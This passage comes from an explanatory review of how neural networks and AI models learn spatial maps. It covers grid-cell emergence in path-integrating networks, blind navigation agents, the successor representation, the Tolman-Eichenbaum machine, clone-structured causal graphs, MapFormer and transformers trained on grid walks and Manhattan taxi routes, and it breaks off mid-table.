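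Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that their theory correctly predicts both when grid cells appear and when they don't. This is a fair reply, since the theory does rule out plain bell-shaped targets in large arenas, and needing particular settings doesn't refute the theory if the brain has them. They also released new code in which bell-shaped targets did produce lattices, though square ones, and reported that the softmax grids persist when the bump width changes.

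Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) checked both results in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. The new code used a more elaborate network with 50% dropout. When they lowered the dropout or changed the learning rate, the lattices vanished, but the network still tracked its position. The test of bump widths had covered only 11 to 13 cm, against 8 to 20 cm in the original study. The replies had also used 4,096 units instead of 1,024, so Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the wider test with 4,096 units and found the grids as fragile as before. They also found that forcing activity to be non-negative increased square lattices even more than hexagonal ones, which the theory doesn't predict.

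The critics' most damaging point comes from Sorscher and colleagues' own earlier results, which show that a shallow network trained only to compress and reconstruct the place-cell targets can develop the same grids. That network receives no velocity input and has nothing to integrate, so it is hard to maintain that path integration alone produces grid cells, although path integration with a suitable target sometimes does. Other objectives can also produce grids. In 2022, Xu and colleagues got lattices from bell-shaped targets by also requiring distances between nearby places in the network's activations to be proportional to their distances in the room. A team that included several of the critics later used a similar requirement, along with others, to produce several modules at once.

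### Grid and place units from predicting the senses

In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, published in May 2026, Wang, Morris and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict what a simulated animal will sense next. The animal senses 1,024 channels whose values vary smoothly across a 220 cm arena, so neighbouring places have similar values. At each step the network receives the current values, some of them masked, along with how far the animal has turned and how fast it is moving. The network never receives coordinates, either as input or as a training target, and there is no place-cell target to choose.

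The network has 2,048 units, and only half of them receive outside input. The main constraint is Dale's law, a rule of thumb about real neurons, which requires each unit to either excite all the units it connects to or inhibit all of them. In this network, 80% of the units excite and 20% inhibit. More active units also get more random noise.

After training, 58 units counted as grid cells, most of them units that received no outside input, and 307 counted as place cells. Wang and colleagues argue that to make predictions, the network has to restore the masked input, which favours units tied to particular places, and update its position estimate as the animal moves, which favours a grid.

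They then trained 1,000 versions, combining ten levels of noise in the units, ten levels of masking and ten rates at which activity decays. Place cells appeared in nearly all of them. Grid-like units were more common with more noise. With heavy masking, grid-like units failed to form and place cells spread into the half of the network without input. The decay rate had less effect.

Several of the results match recordings from animals:

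- Place cells form before grid cells, as they do in young rodents.
- When the arena becomes a hairpin maze of narrow corridors, the grids break up from corridor to corridor, and they recover in the open arena.
- In two rooms joined by a corridor, some units start with a separate grid in each room and end with one that spans both.
- In three dimensions the grid-like units are orderly only locally, as in flying bats.

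The network keeps learning in each new arena, although the abstract describes these results as achieved "without retraining". Only the design and the training task stay the same. The model also makes testable predictions, for example that place cells should keep their locations in the hairpin maze while the grids break up.

This answers the part of the objection about hand-made targets, since the network isn't given place cells to reproduce. It answers the concern about fragility less fully. Across ten random seeds, the number of grid units averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 19, while the number of place units stayed close to 299. These counts use a grid score threshold of 0.3, and those for the 1,000 versions use 0.1, both far below the 0.8 that Schaeffer and colleagues required. Removing Dale's law reduced the number of grid units from 58 to 3, and letting the units learn a constant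 offset left none. These constraints are easier to defend biologically than a difference of softmaxes, but Wang and colleagues adopted them after a simpler design had produced only stripes and irregular patches. The network also has only one module. Its sensory channels have built-in widths of 6 to 12 cm, and if the grid spacing turned out to follow those widths, part of the old objection would apply again.

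The model doesn't support the original claim about path integration either. Grid and place units still formed when Wang and colleagues removed the movement signal altogether, presumably because the network could infer movement from changes in its sensory input.

### Blind agents with maps in memory

A network that tracks its position in an empty arena represents its own coordinates but not walls or routes. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied a task where obstacles matter, in which agents had to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses they had never visited. The agents could step forward 25 cm, turn by 10 degrees or stop, and they could not see, hear or feel anything. Unlike the networks above, they did not have to integrate their movements, because they received their position and heading relative to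 the start. Training rewarded them only for getting closer to the goal and reaching it, and gave them no map to copy.

The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Their path efficiency, which compares the route with the shortest possible one and counts failures as zero, was 62.9%. A simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way had an efficiency of 46%, even when given the better direction to turn at each wall. Agents without memory almost always failed, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

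Wijmans and colleagues tested what an agent's memory held by giving it to a second agent. The first agent walked from start to goal, and the second then began the same trip with the first one's final memory. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, about 13 points higher than in the fairest comparisons, where second agents were trained in the same way but given an empty memory or one from an untrained network. The memory worked equally well for the trip back from the goal to the start. The second agent also took shortcuts through places the first had never been, which a stored list of turns would not allow.

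They also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the memory. The drawn and true open space overlapped on 32.5% of the area covered by either, compared with 12.5% for an untrained agent's memory. Some of this overlap comes from what the drawing network had learned about houses. When the agent had followed one wall, the network often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The floor plan is weaker evidence than the transplant, which shows that another agent can use the memory to navigate.

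The maps were selective because the agents tended to forget detours, which also partly explains the shortcuts. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of floor plans in the memories of agents with a depth camera. They suspect that an agent that can see has easier ways to succeed.

### A map from predicting the next view

A network can still learn a map from vision if its training task requires it to connect views over time. In *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, Gornet and Thomson (2023) had an agent walk around a 40-by-65-block landscape with a cave, a forest and a river in the video game Minecraft. A network received the sequence of images from the walk and learned to predict the next one, without coordinates or any record of the agent's movements.

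A neural network probe estimated the agent's position from the predictive network with an average error of 5.04 blocks, and more than 80% of the errors were below 7.3 blocks. For comparison, Gornet and Thomson trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs single images. With the autoencoder, more than 80% of the position errors were below 13.1 blocks.

Their second environment shows more clearly why prediction helps. It is a ring of five rooms, two of them red and identical. This is aliased observation, where the same sensory input occurs in more than one place. No function of a single image can tell the red rooms apart, and the autoencoder confused them, with an average error of 5.0 blocks. The predictive network had an average error of 0.07 blocks, because the images seen before entering a red room show which one it is.

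Its individual units also resembled place cells, each active mainly in one compact region covering about a tenth of the landscape. The size of these regions means little, because Gornet and Thomson counted a unit as active only when its output was in the top tenth of its values. Their probe, like any other, doesn't show that the network uses the map.

### What a resemblance to brain cells proves

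Finding grid cells in a network doesn't show that it solves the same problem as the brain, because grids have emerged in networks that track velocity, in one that only compresses place-cell patterns and in one that predicts its sensory input without any movement signal. Knowing the task isn't enough to predict grids either, since thousands of networks trained to track their position didn't develop them. A referee of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a review of this research, distinguished two legitimate arguments. Researchers can take the biological constraints as given, in which case the appearance of grids supports the proposed function, or they can start from a function that is already certain and use the model to help identify the constraints. Critics object that researchers used path-integration networks to try to establish both the function and the constraints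 at once.

A close match to brain recordings doesn't settle the matter either. Nayebi and colleagues reported in 2021 that path-integrating networks could predict the activity of a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice could. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the networks that predicted best were those whose activity varied along the most independent dimensions, which gives a statistical fit more signals to combine. They called their evidence preliminary, but two other groups found the same pattern in models of vision and hearing.

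A unit can also fire like a grid cell without playing the same role in path integration. In some of these networks, units with striped firing patterns seemed to update the position estimate, and the networks could still path integrate without the grid units. In the brain, by contrast, disrupting grid cells impairs path integration.

The spatial firing patterns of a network's units are therefore a poor guide to whether it has a map. Most of the networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained estimated their position to within 10 cm and had no grid cells. Wijmans and colleagues never determined whether their blind agents had grid cells, but the transplanted memories helped a second agent find its way.

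## Algorithms that learn a map as a graph

The blind agents' memories worked as maps, but nobody could inspect them to see which place led to which. Other algorithms are designed with a specific component for the map, so researchers know in advance where to look. Four examples are the successor representation, the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, the clone-structured causal graph and MapFormer. They differ mainly in how much of the map the designers supply and how much the algorithm learns.

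### The successor representation

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, is a table with an entry for every pair of places. The entry is the number of visits an agent starting at the first place can expect to make to the second, with later visits counting for less. Let T(s, s′) be the probability that the agent moves from s to s′ in one step, and let γ be a discount between 0 and 1. The table is

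M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

where the identity matrix I counts the agent's presence at its starting place.

For example, suppose an agent moves around a ring of four places, A, B, C and D, stepping to each neighbour with probability ½. If γ is 0.5, M is 7/6 for the starting place, 1/3 for each neighbour and 1/6 for the place opposite. The entry from A to C is 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6 because the agent must first step to B or D, and both have an entry of 1/3 for C.

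The agent doesn't need to know T. After each move from s to s′, it can adjust the row of M that belongs to s:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α[1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

Here α is a learning rate and 1ₛ is a row of zeros with a 1 at s. The agent multiplies M by the rewards to get the value of each place. A reward of 6 at D makes D worth 7, A and C worth 2 each, and B worth 1, so the agent reaches D by always moving to a neighbour with the highest value.

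Because M contains no rewards, an agent can learn it while exploring and use it as soon as it finds out where the food is. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) simulated Tolman's latent learning this way. The simulated agent first wandered through a maze without rewards and was then placed directly at a spot where it received one. The values it computed immediately afterwards pointed along the shortest path from the start to that spot.

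Now suppose a wall goes up between A and D, and the agent turns back whenever it reaches a dead end. Recomputing M from the new T makes A worth only 0.27 and C worth 1.87, so an agent at B should go to C. In the old M, A and C are still worth 2 each, so the agent may well walk to A and find the wall. If it repeatedly starts at A, finds the wall and turns back to B, it corrects only A's row of M. A's value falls to 0.5, but B's value stays at 1 when it should be 0.53.

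On such a small ring this does little harm, because the corrected place is next to B. In a larger maze, the rows for places further back still contain the old route. When Russek and colleagues let their agent discover a barrier only from the neighbouring square, its values at the start still led towards the barrier, and no parameter settings prevented this. Storing T and recomputing M before each decision fixes the problem, but the agent then has a transition graph, and M is only a summary of it.

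M also depends on how the agent behaved while learning, because T depends on both the layout and the agent's habits. Whittington, McCaffary and colleagues (2022), in *How to build a cognitive map*, note that the values computed from M may therefore no longer be optimal when rewards move, even if the layout stays the same.

According to the same review, Stachenfeld and colleagues observed that the rows of M look like place cells and its eigenvectors look like grid cells. An eigenvector is a pattern over places that the matrix only scales up or down. M is built from powers of T, so the two matrices share their eigenvectors, and any method that stores the transitions of an open room would contain the same grid-like patterns. Yamazaki (2026) used a version of this idea in which place fields cluster around objects and rewards, as they do in animals.

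### The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine

An agent with a successor representation has to relearn M in every new building, even if the rooms have the same layout. The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine avoids this by representing a building's layout separately from its contents. Whittington, Muller and colleagues described it in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (2020) and named it after Tolman and the memory researcher Howard Eichenbaum.

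The machine receives a sequence of observations and actions and predicts the next observation. Suppose it sees a cat, goes north and sees a dog, goes east and sees a frog, goes south and sees a pig, and then goes west. It has never gone west from a pig, but in a grid those four moves lead back to the start, so the next observation should be the cat.

To predict this, the machine keeps a vector g for its location and updates it with a separate weight matrix for each action:

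gₜ₊₁ = σ(gₜWₐ)

where Wₐ is the matrix for action a and σ is a nonlinear function. This is path integration with learned rules. At each step the machine also multiplies every element of g by every element of the observation x and stores the products in a fast memory. After the move west, it uses the new g to look up what it saw there before. It can also use the current observation to look up where it last saw the same thing, which helps to correct errors in g.

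The machine trains in many environments that share a layout but contain different objects. The matrices Wₐ change slowly to reduce prediction errors across all the environments, while the fast memory changes at every step and starts empty in each new environment. To predict well, the machine must give each place its own g and arrive at the same g whenever it returns to that place, whichever route it takes.

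After training, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine could enter a new environment and predict what it would see when it returned to a place by a link it had never used. Its accuracy rose with the number of places it had visited, and it did not need to try every link. In one example from Whittington and colleagues, 18 steps are enough to infer all 42 links of a grid. The same method worked on family trees. Given that Bob is Cat's brother and Cat is Fran's mother, the model inferred that Fran is Bob's niece.

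Some units of g developed grid-like firing patterns that carried over between environments. Units in the memory behaved more like place cells, and the locations where they fired changed between environments. The grid-like patterns arose without the hand-designed place-cell targets that caused problems in the path-integration networks, though the designers built in the split between layout and content.

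The transfer works only if an action has the same effect everywhere. A hidden wormhole, like those in the virtual mazes that people walked through, would presumably make g inaccurate until the memory corrected it.

The machine turns out to be closely related to a transformer. A transformer's attention mechanism compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and then averages the earlier tokens' value vectors, giving more weight to closer matches. For a query qₜ, keys k_τ and values v_τ of length d, the result is

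Σ_τ softmax(qₜ·k_τ/√d) v_τ

where softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, showed that one step of the machine's memory lookup, without its nonlinear function, comes to

Σ_τ α(gₜ·g_τ) x_τ

with α roughly constant. The two have the same form if the location codes serve as both queries and keys and the observations serve as values. In the cat example, the location code after the move west matches the first stored code best, so the lookup returns mostly "cat". The lookup has no softmax, and treating α as constant is an assumption, so the match is close but not exact.

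A transformer also needs position encodings, vectors that indicate where each token is in the sequence. In the machine, g serves this purpose. The researchers then built a transformer whose position encodings follow the machine's update rule for g. It developed grid-like encodings and learned much faster than the original machine. The researchers did not consider the speed comparison fair, because they had not optimised the original machine for speed and had stopped training it at 20,000 updates, although it can need 50,000.

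### Clone-structured causal graphs

A clone-structured causal graph learns each link from experience, so it can represent any layout, whereas the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine needs a regular one. The main obstacle to learning the graph is aliased observation, which *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations* (2023) describes as several nodes producing the same observation. The two red rooms in Minecraft are an example. An algorithm that treated identical observations as the same place would merge the two rooms into one node with the exits of both.

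George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021), in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, gave each observation a fixed number of hidden copies, or clones. Every copy of "red" produces the observation red, but each has its own links to other copies. If xₙ is the observation at step n, aₙ the action and zₙ the hidden copy, the model gives a whole walk the probability

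Σ P(z₁) Π P(zₙ₊₁, aₙ | zₙ)

where the sum runs over every way of assigning each observation to one of its copies. Learning consists of finding link probabilities that make the observed walks likely.

A corridor shows how this separates two rooms that look the same. From west to east, the corridor has a blue lobby, a red room, a white hall, a second red room and a green garden. The agent walks east through it many times. The model has two copies of red and one of each other colour, and its transition probabilities start at random values. In this example, going east initially leads from blue to copy 1, from copy 1 to white, from white to copy 2 and from copy 2 to green, each with probability 0.6.

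The standard training method, expectation maximisation, alternates between two steps. The first estimates the probability that the agent was at each copy, using the observations before and after. For a red room between blue and white, copy 1 has a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and copy 2 a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the probability of copy 1 is 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. The second step counts the expected transitions and converts the counts into new link probabilities, which raises the four links that started at 0.6 to 0.69. Further rounds raise them to 0.84, 0.96 and then more than 0.99, by which point copy 1 represents the western room and copy 2 the eastern one.

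If all the starting probabilities had been exactly 0.5, no round would have changed them. Training can also stall at an imperfect map. George and colleagues therefore add a small constant to every transition count and finish with a procedure that assigns each step entirely to its most likely copy.

They tested the method on a room of 48 places with only four colours. It recovered the layout from a random walk of 50,000 steps, using exactly 48 copies. It also combined separate walks through two overlapping rooms into one map, which gave it routes between parts that the agent had never visited in a single walk. The model correctly kept the overlap separate from a second patch that looked identical. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) used such a graph to learn a map of 105 locations with six tile colours.

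The method has trouble when identical surroundings go on for too long. In an empty room where only the places near the walls look different, it learned a 6×8 layout perfectly but confused a few places in the middle of a 9×11 one. *Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2022) trained it on two identical rooms that faced the same way and were joined by a corridor. Unlike the single red rooms above, each of these contained many places, and the model used the same copies in both. Rats' place cells also repeat their firing patterns across such rooms, but according to Whittington and colleagues' review, their grid cells eventually distinguish the rooms.

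### Planning on the graph

To plan a route, the algorithm fixes the current copy and the goal and infers the steps between them. Starting from the western red room, it computes which copies the agent could reach after one step, two steps and so on. The agent can first reach the green garden after three steps, and a backward pass then recovers the actions, which are all moves east. An agent that sees red but doesn't know which red room it is in can find out by moving one step east and checking whether it sees white or green.

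With a graph, handling a blocked passage only requires deleting one link, as with the closed library road. The successor representation fails on this kind of change.

The graph can also help in a new room with the same layout but different colours. George and colleagues kept the links from the old room fixed and relearned only which observation each copy produces. After the agent took a short walk around the edge, the algorithm found shortcuts through unvisited places. Whittington and colleagues nevertheless say that the model has to learn each map from scratch. The disagreement is mostly about whether a researcher or the model identifies what the environments have in common. The graph transfers if a researcher decides that the layouts match and freezes the links, whereas the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine learns the shared structure through training.

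### In what sense the graph is causal

George and colleagues called their model a clone-structured *cognitive* graph, and later papers changed "cognitive" to "causal". Raju and colleagues say the model supports causal semantics and learning from interventions, and *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (2023) describes the graph as the "latent causal structure" of an environment. The graph is causal only in the limited sense that any transition graph is. Its links predict the results of actions, but it has no arrows between the variables that make up a state.

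The links can also reflect the agent's habits. In one of George and colleagues' experiments, an agent ran through a T-shaped maze in a figure of eight, alternating left and right turns. The model learned two copies of every place on the shared central path, one for trips that would turn left and one for trips that would turn right. Rats have "splitter cells" that behave like this. The copies help to predict the agent's next turn, but the left-turn copy has no link to the right arm, even though no wall blocks the way. The map-learning experiments avoid this problem by using random walks.

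### Learning the graph from images

Expectation maximisation needs a fixed list of possible observations, such as four colours, so the original method can't take camera images as input. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs* (Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues, July 2026) makes the whole model trainable by gradient descent, the procedure that trains ordinary neural networks. The model can then be connected to an image network and the two trained together.

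The image network compresses each picture and assigns it to the nearest of a small set of codes, which serve as the colours. A hard choice of code would block the gradients, so during joint training the graph receives a probability for every code instead. This lets errors in predicting the sequence change how the network sorts the images. Training has three phases: the image network first learns alone, then learns together with the graph, and finally stays fixed while the graph learns from hard codes.

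Naive joint training fails because the sequence error grows with the length of the walk and overwhelms the image error, until every picture gets the same code. Nikzad and colleagues prevent this by dividing the sequence error by the number of steps, gradually increasing its weight and penalising uneven use of the codes.

The four test environments had between 16 and 87 places. Each place had a digit, and the agent saw a different handwritten image of that digit on every visit. Different places often looked alike. The learned graph included every true link in all four environments, and it predicted the place an action leads to with 97% to 100% accuracy.

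It also included many false links. When the researchers counted every link with a probability above 0.01, only 16% to 44% were real, with the lowest figure in the largest environment. The share rose to between 95% and 100% when they counted only links that the model's inferred path used more than 20 times in a walk of 10,000 steps. But the agent can only move along real links, so any model that tracks its location well will produce a path made almost entirely of real links, even if its transition table contains many false ones. The accuracy of the model's predictions about actions is better evidence of what it learned, because those predictions come from the table itself.

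The designers still choose the number of codes and copies before training. In the room with a uniform interior, they gave the repeated digit 20 copies and every other digit four. The first phase can include training on the digits' labels, which an agent in an unfamiliar place would not have, but Nikzad and colleagues say that the network learns suitable codes without the labels. The model in *Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* instead expands its map as it explores. Other researchers train a transformer and then extract a graph from it.

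### MapFormer

The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine and its transformer version have to update the location one step at a time, which makes training on long sequences slow. Someone also has to specify in advance which inputs are actions. *MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) removed both requirements in the case of maps where the order of moves doesn't matter.

Many current transformers encode position by rotation. They turn each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's place in the sequence, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. In a MapFormer, the angle depends on what the tokens are. Each token x contributes an amount Δ, computed by learned weights, and the angle at step t is

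θₜ = ω(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ)

where ω is a learned rotation speed.

Suppose "east" adds 10 degrees, "west" subtracts 10 and objects add nothing. In the sequence "east, tree, east, rock, west", the tree is at 10 degrees and the rock at 20. The last move returns the total to 10, the tree's angle, so attention retrieves "tree" as the next token. A single rotation at this speed would return to its starting angle after 36 steps in one direction, so the model uses several speeds. The totals are sums, so a computer can calculate them in parallel.

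One variant, MapWM, rotates the queries and keys directly. The other, MapEM, has a separate location code. It scores how well two tokens match in location and in content, then multiplies the two scores.

Rambaud and colleagues trained the models on walks across grids 64 places wide, where half the places were empty and the rest held random objects. Actions and observations arrived as one stream of tokens with nothing to distinguish them. They scored only the predictions for places that the agent had already visited, since nothing could predict the others. The harder test used walks twice as long on grids twice as wide, with 80% of the places empty:

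| Model | Grids as in training | Smaller, fuller grids | Larger, emptier grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rotary transformer, four layers | 82% | 87% | 68% |
| CoPE (counts selected tokens), four layers | 76% | 86% | 70% |
| MapWM, one number per move | 66% | 74% | 62% |
| MapWM, two numbers per move | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| MapEM | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The MapFormers in the table had one layer. CoPE can count steps forward but can't subtract steps back. The MapWM version with one number per move solved a one-dimensional task but not this one, because a flat grid needs two numbers per move. Inside the successful model, objects contributed almost no movement and opposite actions contributed opposite amounts, as designed.

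MapFormers also generalised on two non-spatial tasks. They copied sequences while ignoring blank tokens, even when the test sequences had twice as many blanks as the training sequences, though CoPE did this too. After training on bracket sequences of length 32 with up to four levels of nesting, MapFormers remained accurate on sequences four times as long or with eight more levels.

On ordinary text, a 12-layer MapWM predicted slightly better than a rotary transformer, with a perplexity of 18.79 compared with 19.14 (lower is better). It was not clearly better on a test of grammar, so it is uncertain whether anything like a map caused the gain.

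The quick summing works only when the order of moves doesn't matter, as when going north then east leads to the same place as going east then north. Order does matter in family relations, since a father's brother is not a brother's father. MapFormers can learn maps where order matters by using more complicated matrices, but they must then multiply the matrices one step at a time.

### What is built in and what is learned

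| Design | Built in | Learned | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor representation | A separate label for each place | Expected visits between places | Contains old routes and habits |
| Tolman-Eichenbaum machine | The set of actions, and separate codes for layout and content | How each action changes location, and what is where | Needs actions that work the same way everywhere |
| Clone-structured causal graph | The observations, the actions and the number of copies | The links between copies | Merges places in long identical stretches |
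| Differentiable version | The actions and the number of codes and copies | The image codes and the links | Adds many weak false links |
| MapFormer | Rotations, and how many numbers describe a move | Which tokens are moves, and how far each goes | Loses its speed when the order of moves matters |

Of these designs, only clone-structured graphs store a transition graph that someone can inspect and edit link by link. MapFormer's location code is a set of coordinates that wrap around. Adding up moves gives the position of a place but not whether the way there is open. In a one-layer MapFormer, "east" adds the same amount to the location code even if the agent has just walked into a wall.

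In exchange, MapFormer and the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine can infer links they have never observed, because the rules of a grid apply everywhere. A clone-structured graph could represent a city full of one-way streets, but it needs enough experience to learn them. Rambaud and colleagues didn't test the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine or the clone-structured graph, because neither can process a sequence in parallel, so the results don't show that MapFormer would predict better than either.

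The ordinary transformer in those tests had no component designed for a map, yet it predicted 82% of the revisited places correctly on grids like those in its training. It may have learned part of a map, or shortcuts such as recognising when the agent has just reversed its last step. Its accuracy fell to 68% on longer walks, which is consistent with either explanation.

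## Transformers trained on walks and routes

An ordinary transformer has no component reserved for a map. Researchers have trained such networks on walks across grids, taxi routes through Manhattan and the orbits of planets, and disagree about whether the networks form maps. The answer depends partly on what a network must track to predict the next move.

### What good prediction requires

Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin toss (0 or 1), and repeats this cycle forever. An observer who knows the cycle starts watching at a random moment and sees a 1. It was either the fixed 1 or a coin toss, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. So the machine will next toss its coin with probability 2/3 or print its fixed 0 with probability 1/3. These probabilities are the observer's belief state. If another 1 follows, the first must have been the fixed 1 and the second the coin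 toss, so the observer knows the machine's place in the cycle from then on.

In general, let η be a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i prints x and moves to state j. After x appears, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

A good predictor must keep track of more than the odds of the next symbol. After either "10" or "01", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the symbol after that is certain to be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

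The same rule applies to a walk. If several rooms look alike, the belief is spread over all of them until something distinguishes them. If the walker knows its starting point and every move, the belief shrinks to the walker's current position.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers encode such beliefs. They trained a small transformer on sequences from a machine with three hidden states. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear probe that predicted the three probabilities from the 64 activations reproduced the fractal, even when fitted on only 20% of the inputs. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the probe placed every input at the centre of the triangle. Any network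 that linearly encodes the right probabilities will produce the same fractal.

A second machine printed two random bits and then a third that depended on both. Many of the beliefs an observer can hold about this machine's state give the same odds for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit odds. The network therefore encoded information about bits beyond the next one, although Shai and colleagues found it only by probing the activations of all layers together. They did not test whether the network uses these representations.

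Belief states could require an impractical number of dimensions in a complicated world. For example, a world with ten independent parts, each with three states, has 59,049 joint states. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers encode independent parts in separate subspaces, which would need only 20 dimensions in this example. Other researchers have found belief states in recurrent networks (*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, 2025) and in large language models, where they lie along curved surfaces (*The Shape of Beliefs*, 2026).

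However, a transformer doesn't have to carry a belief forward from step to step. As Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, attention lets it look up earlier tokens, so next-token training alone doesn't force it to compress the past into one summary. It could recompute its position from the full list of moves at each step.

Small transformers do this in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026). They learned to predict random walks on a square grid that had to reach a fixed endpoint after exactly 20 steps. The first attention layer gives every earlier move about the same weight, and opposite moves contribute opposite vectors. Its output therefore contains the average move,

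(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ)/t = xₜ/t

where Δᵢ is the i-th move and xₜ is the position after t moves. After "right, right, up, left", the average is a quarter of a step right and a quarter of a step up. The layer also encodes the number of moves, which is enough to recover the position. In one version, obstacles made the best prediction identical at three different positions, and the network still kept them apart. Recurrent networks predicted equally well, but their activations mixed position with other information.

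The researchers gave these networks walks of at most eight moves and did not test them on longer walks or other grids. Except at obstacles, each move also had the same effect everywhere, so a network could compute its position by adding up the moves, without learning which places connect.

### Random walks and shortest paths

A grid with named places is harder, because the network has to work out each new layout from the walk itself. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million parameters, on walks through 4×4 grids. Each place had a random two-letter name that changed with every sequence, so memorising names did not help. A sequence looked like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef".

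The foraging model learned to predict random walks of 120 steps. The shortest-path model received a walk that visited all 16 places exactly once and had to produce a shortest route between two of them. The hybrid model began as a copy of the shortest-path model and trained further on the same task, but with random walks of 10 to 50 steps instead of walks that visited every place once.

The foraging model predicted a valid next step 98.3% of the time on 5×5 grids, which were larger than any it had trained on. It always completed tours that visited every place and returned to the start. After two or three steps it was 100% accurate because it strongly favoured reversing its last move, which is always legal. Accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps and recovered to more than 96% beyond 30 steps, by which point the preference for reversing had almost disappeared.

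The shortest-path model solved every problem of the kind it had trained on but none with a context of a different length. On 5×5 grids, it found 3.6% of the routes from one edge to the opposite edge. The hybrid model was more than 97% accurate with random walks of 10 to 50 steps and averaged 42.2% on 5×5 grids. These figures aren't directly comparable with the foraging model's 98.3%, because any legal move counts as a valid next step for the foraging model, while a shortest route has to be right from start to finish.

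In the foraging model, a linear probe for a place's coordinates had an R² of 0.15 at the first layer and about 0.93 at layer 8. In the last layers, corners, edges and central places formed separate clusters, according to the moves they allow. In the shortest-path model, places that mirror each other across the middle of the grid had nearly identical representations.

Baumgartner and colleagues then had the foraging model complete loops of 4 to 12 steps while they set the activations of all earlier direction tokens, such as "EAST", to zero at the input to one layer at a time. Removing the directions in early layers reduced the model's accuracy almost to zero, but removing them at layer 8 or later had no effect. By layer 8, the model had evidently combined the directions into another representation, probably the coordinates. The shortest-path and hybrid models depended on the direction tokens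 in all 12 layers.

Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this difference to exploratory training data. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the models also differed in their objective, their context length and which tokens counted towards the training score. The foraging model was scored on predicting the walk itself, whereas the other two were scored only on the routes they produced. The hybrid model received random walks and still depended on direction tokens, so being scored on the walk may matter more than seeing one. But the hybrid model also started from the shortest-path model's weights, which could explain why it depended on those tokens.

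The removal test also measured different things: loop completion in one model and shortest routes in the others. A direction token's activations may also hold information that attention copied from other tokens, so setting them to zero could delete part of a map.

### The Manhattan taxi study

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-directional links. Each sequence contained a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They took trips from taxi records and generated three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and random walks.

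The networks initially appeared to perform well. The one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. Every network's top prediction was a legal move almost 100% of the time, and probes identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy.

Predicting legal next moves is weak evidence that a network has learned a map. For example, suppose a taxi starts at stop 1 on a street with four stops, numbered from left to right, and can move left (L) or right (R) but not past either end. The histories R and RRL both lead to stop 2, so they must allow the same continuations. The histories R and RR lead to stops 2 and 3, which both allow L or R as the next move. Telling these stops apart takes a second move, because RR is legal from stop 2 but runs off the end from stop 3. On a street with 1,000 stops, a network that always allowed both moves would be right at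 998 of them while keeping no record of its position.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, states that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. Vafa and colleagues derived two tests from it.

The compression test takes two histories that end at the same intersection with the same destination. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the network after one history and checked whether the network also gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the other. The pair failed if any continuation did. The distinction test takes two histories that end in different states. A continuation distinguishes them if it is valid after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Among the continuations that the network accepts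 only after the first history, precision is the share that actually distinguish the two.

They also tested the networks with detours, replacing some of the chosen moves with random legal ones:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
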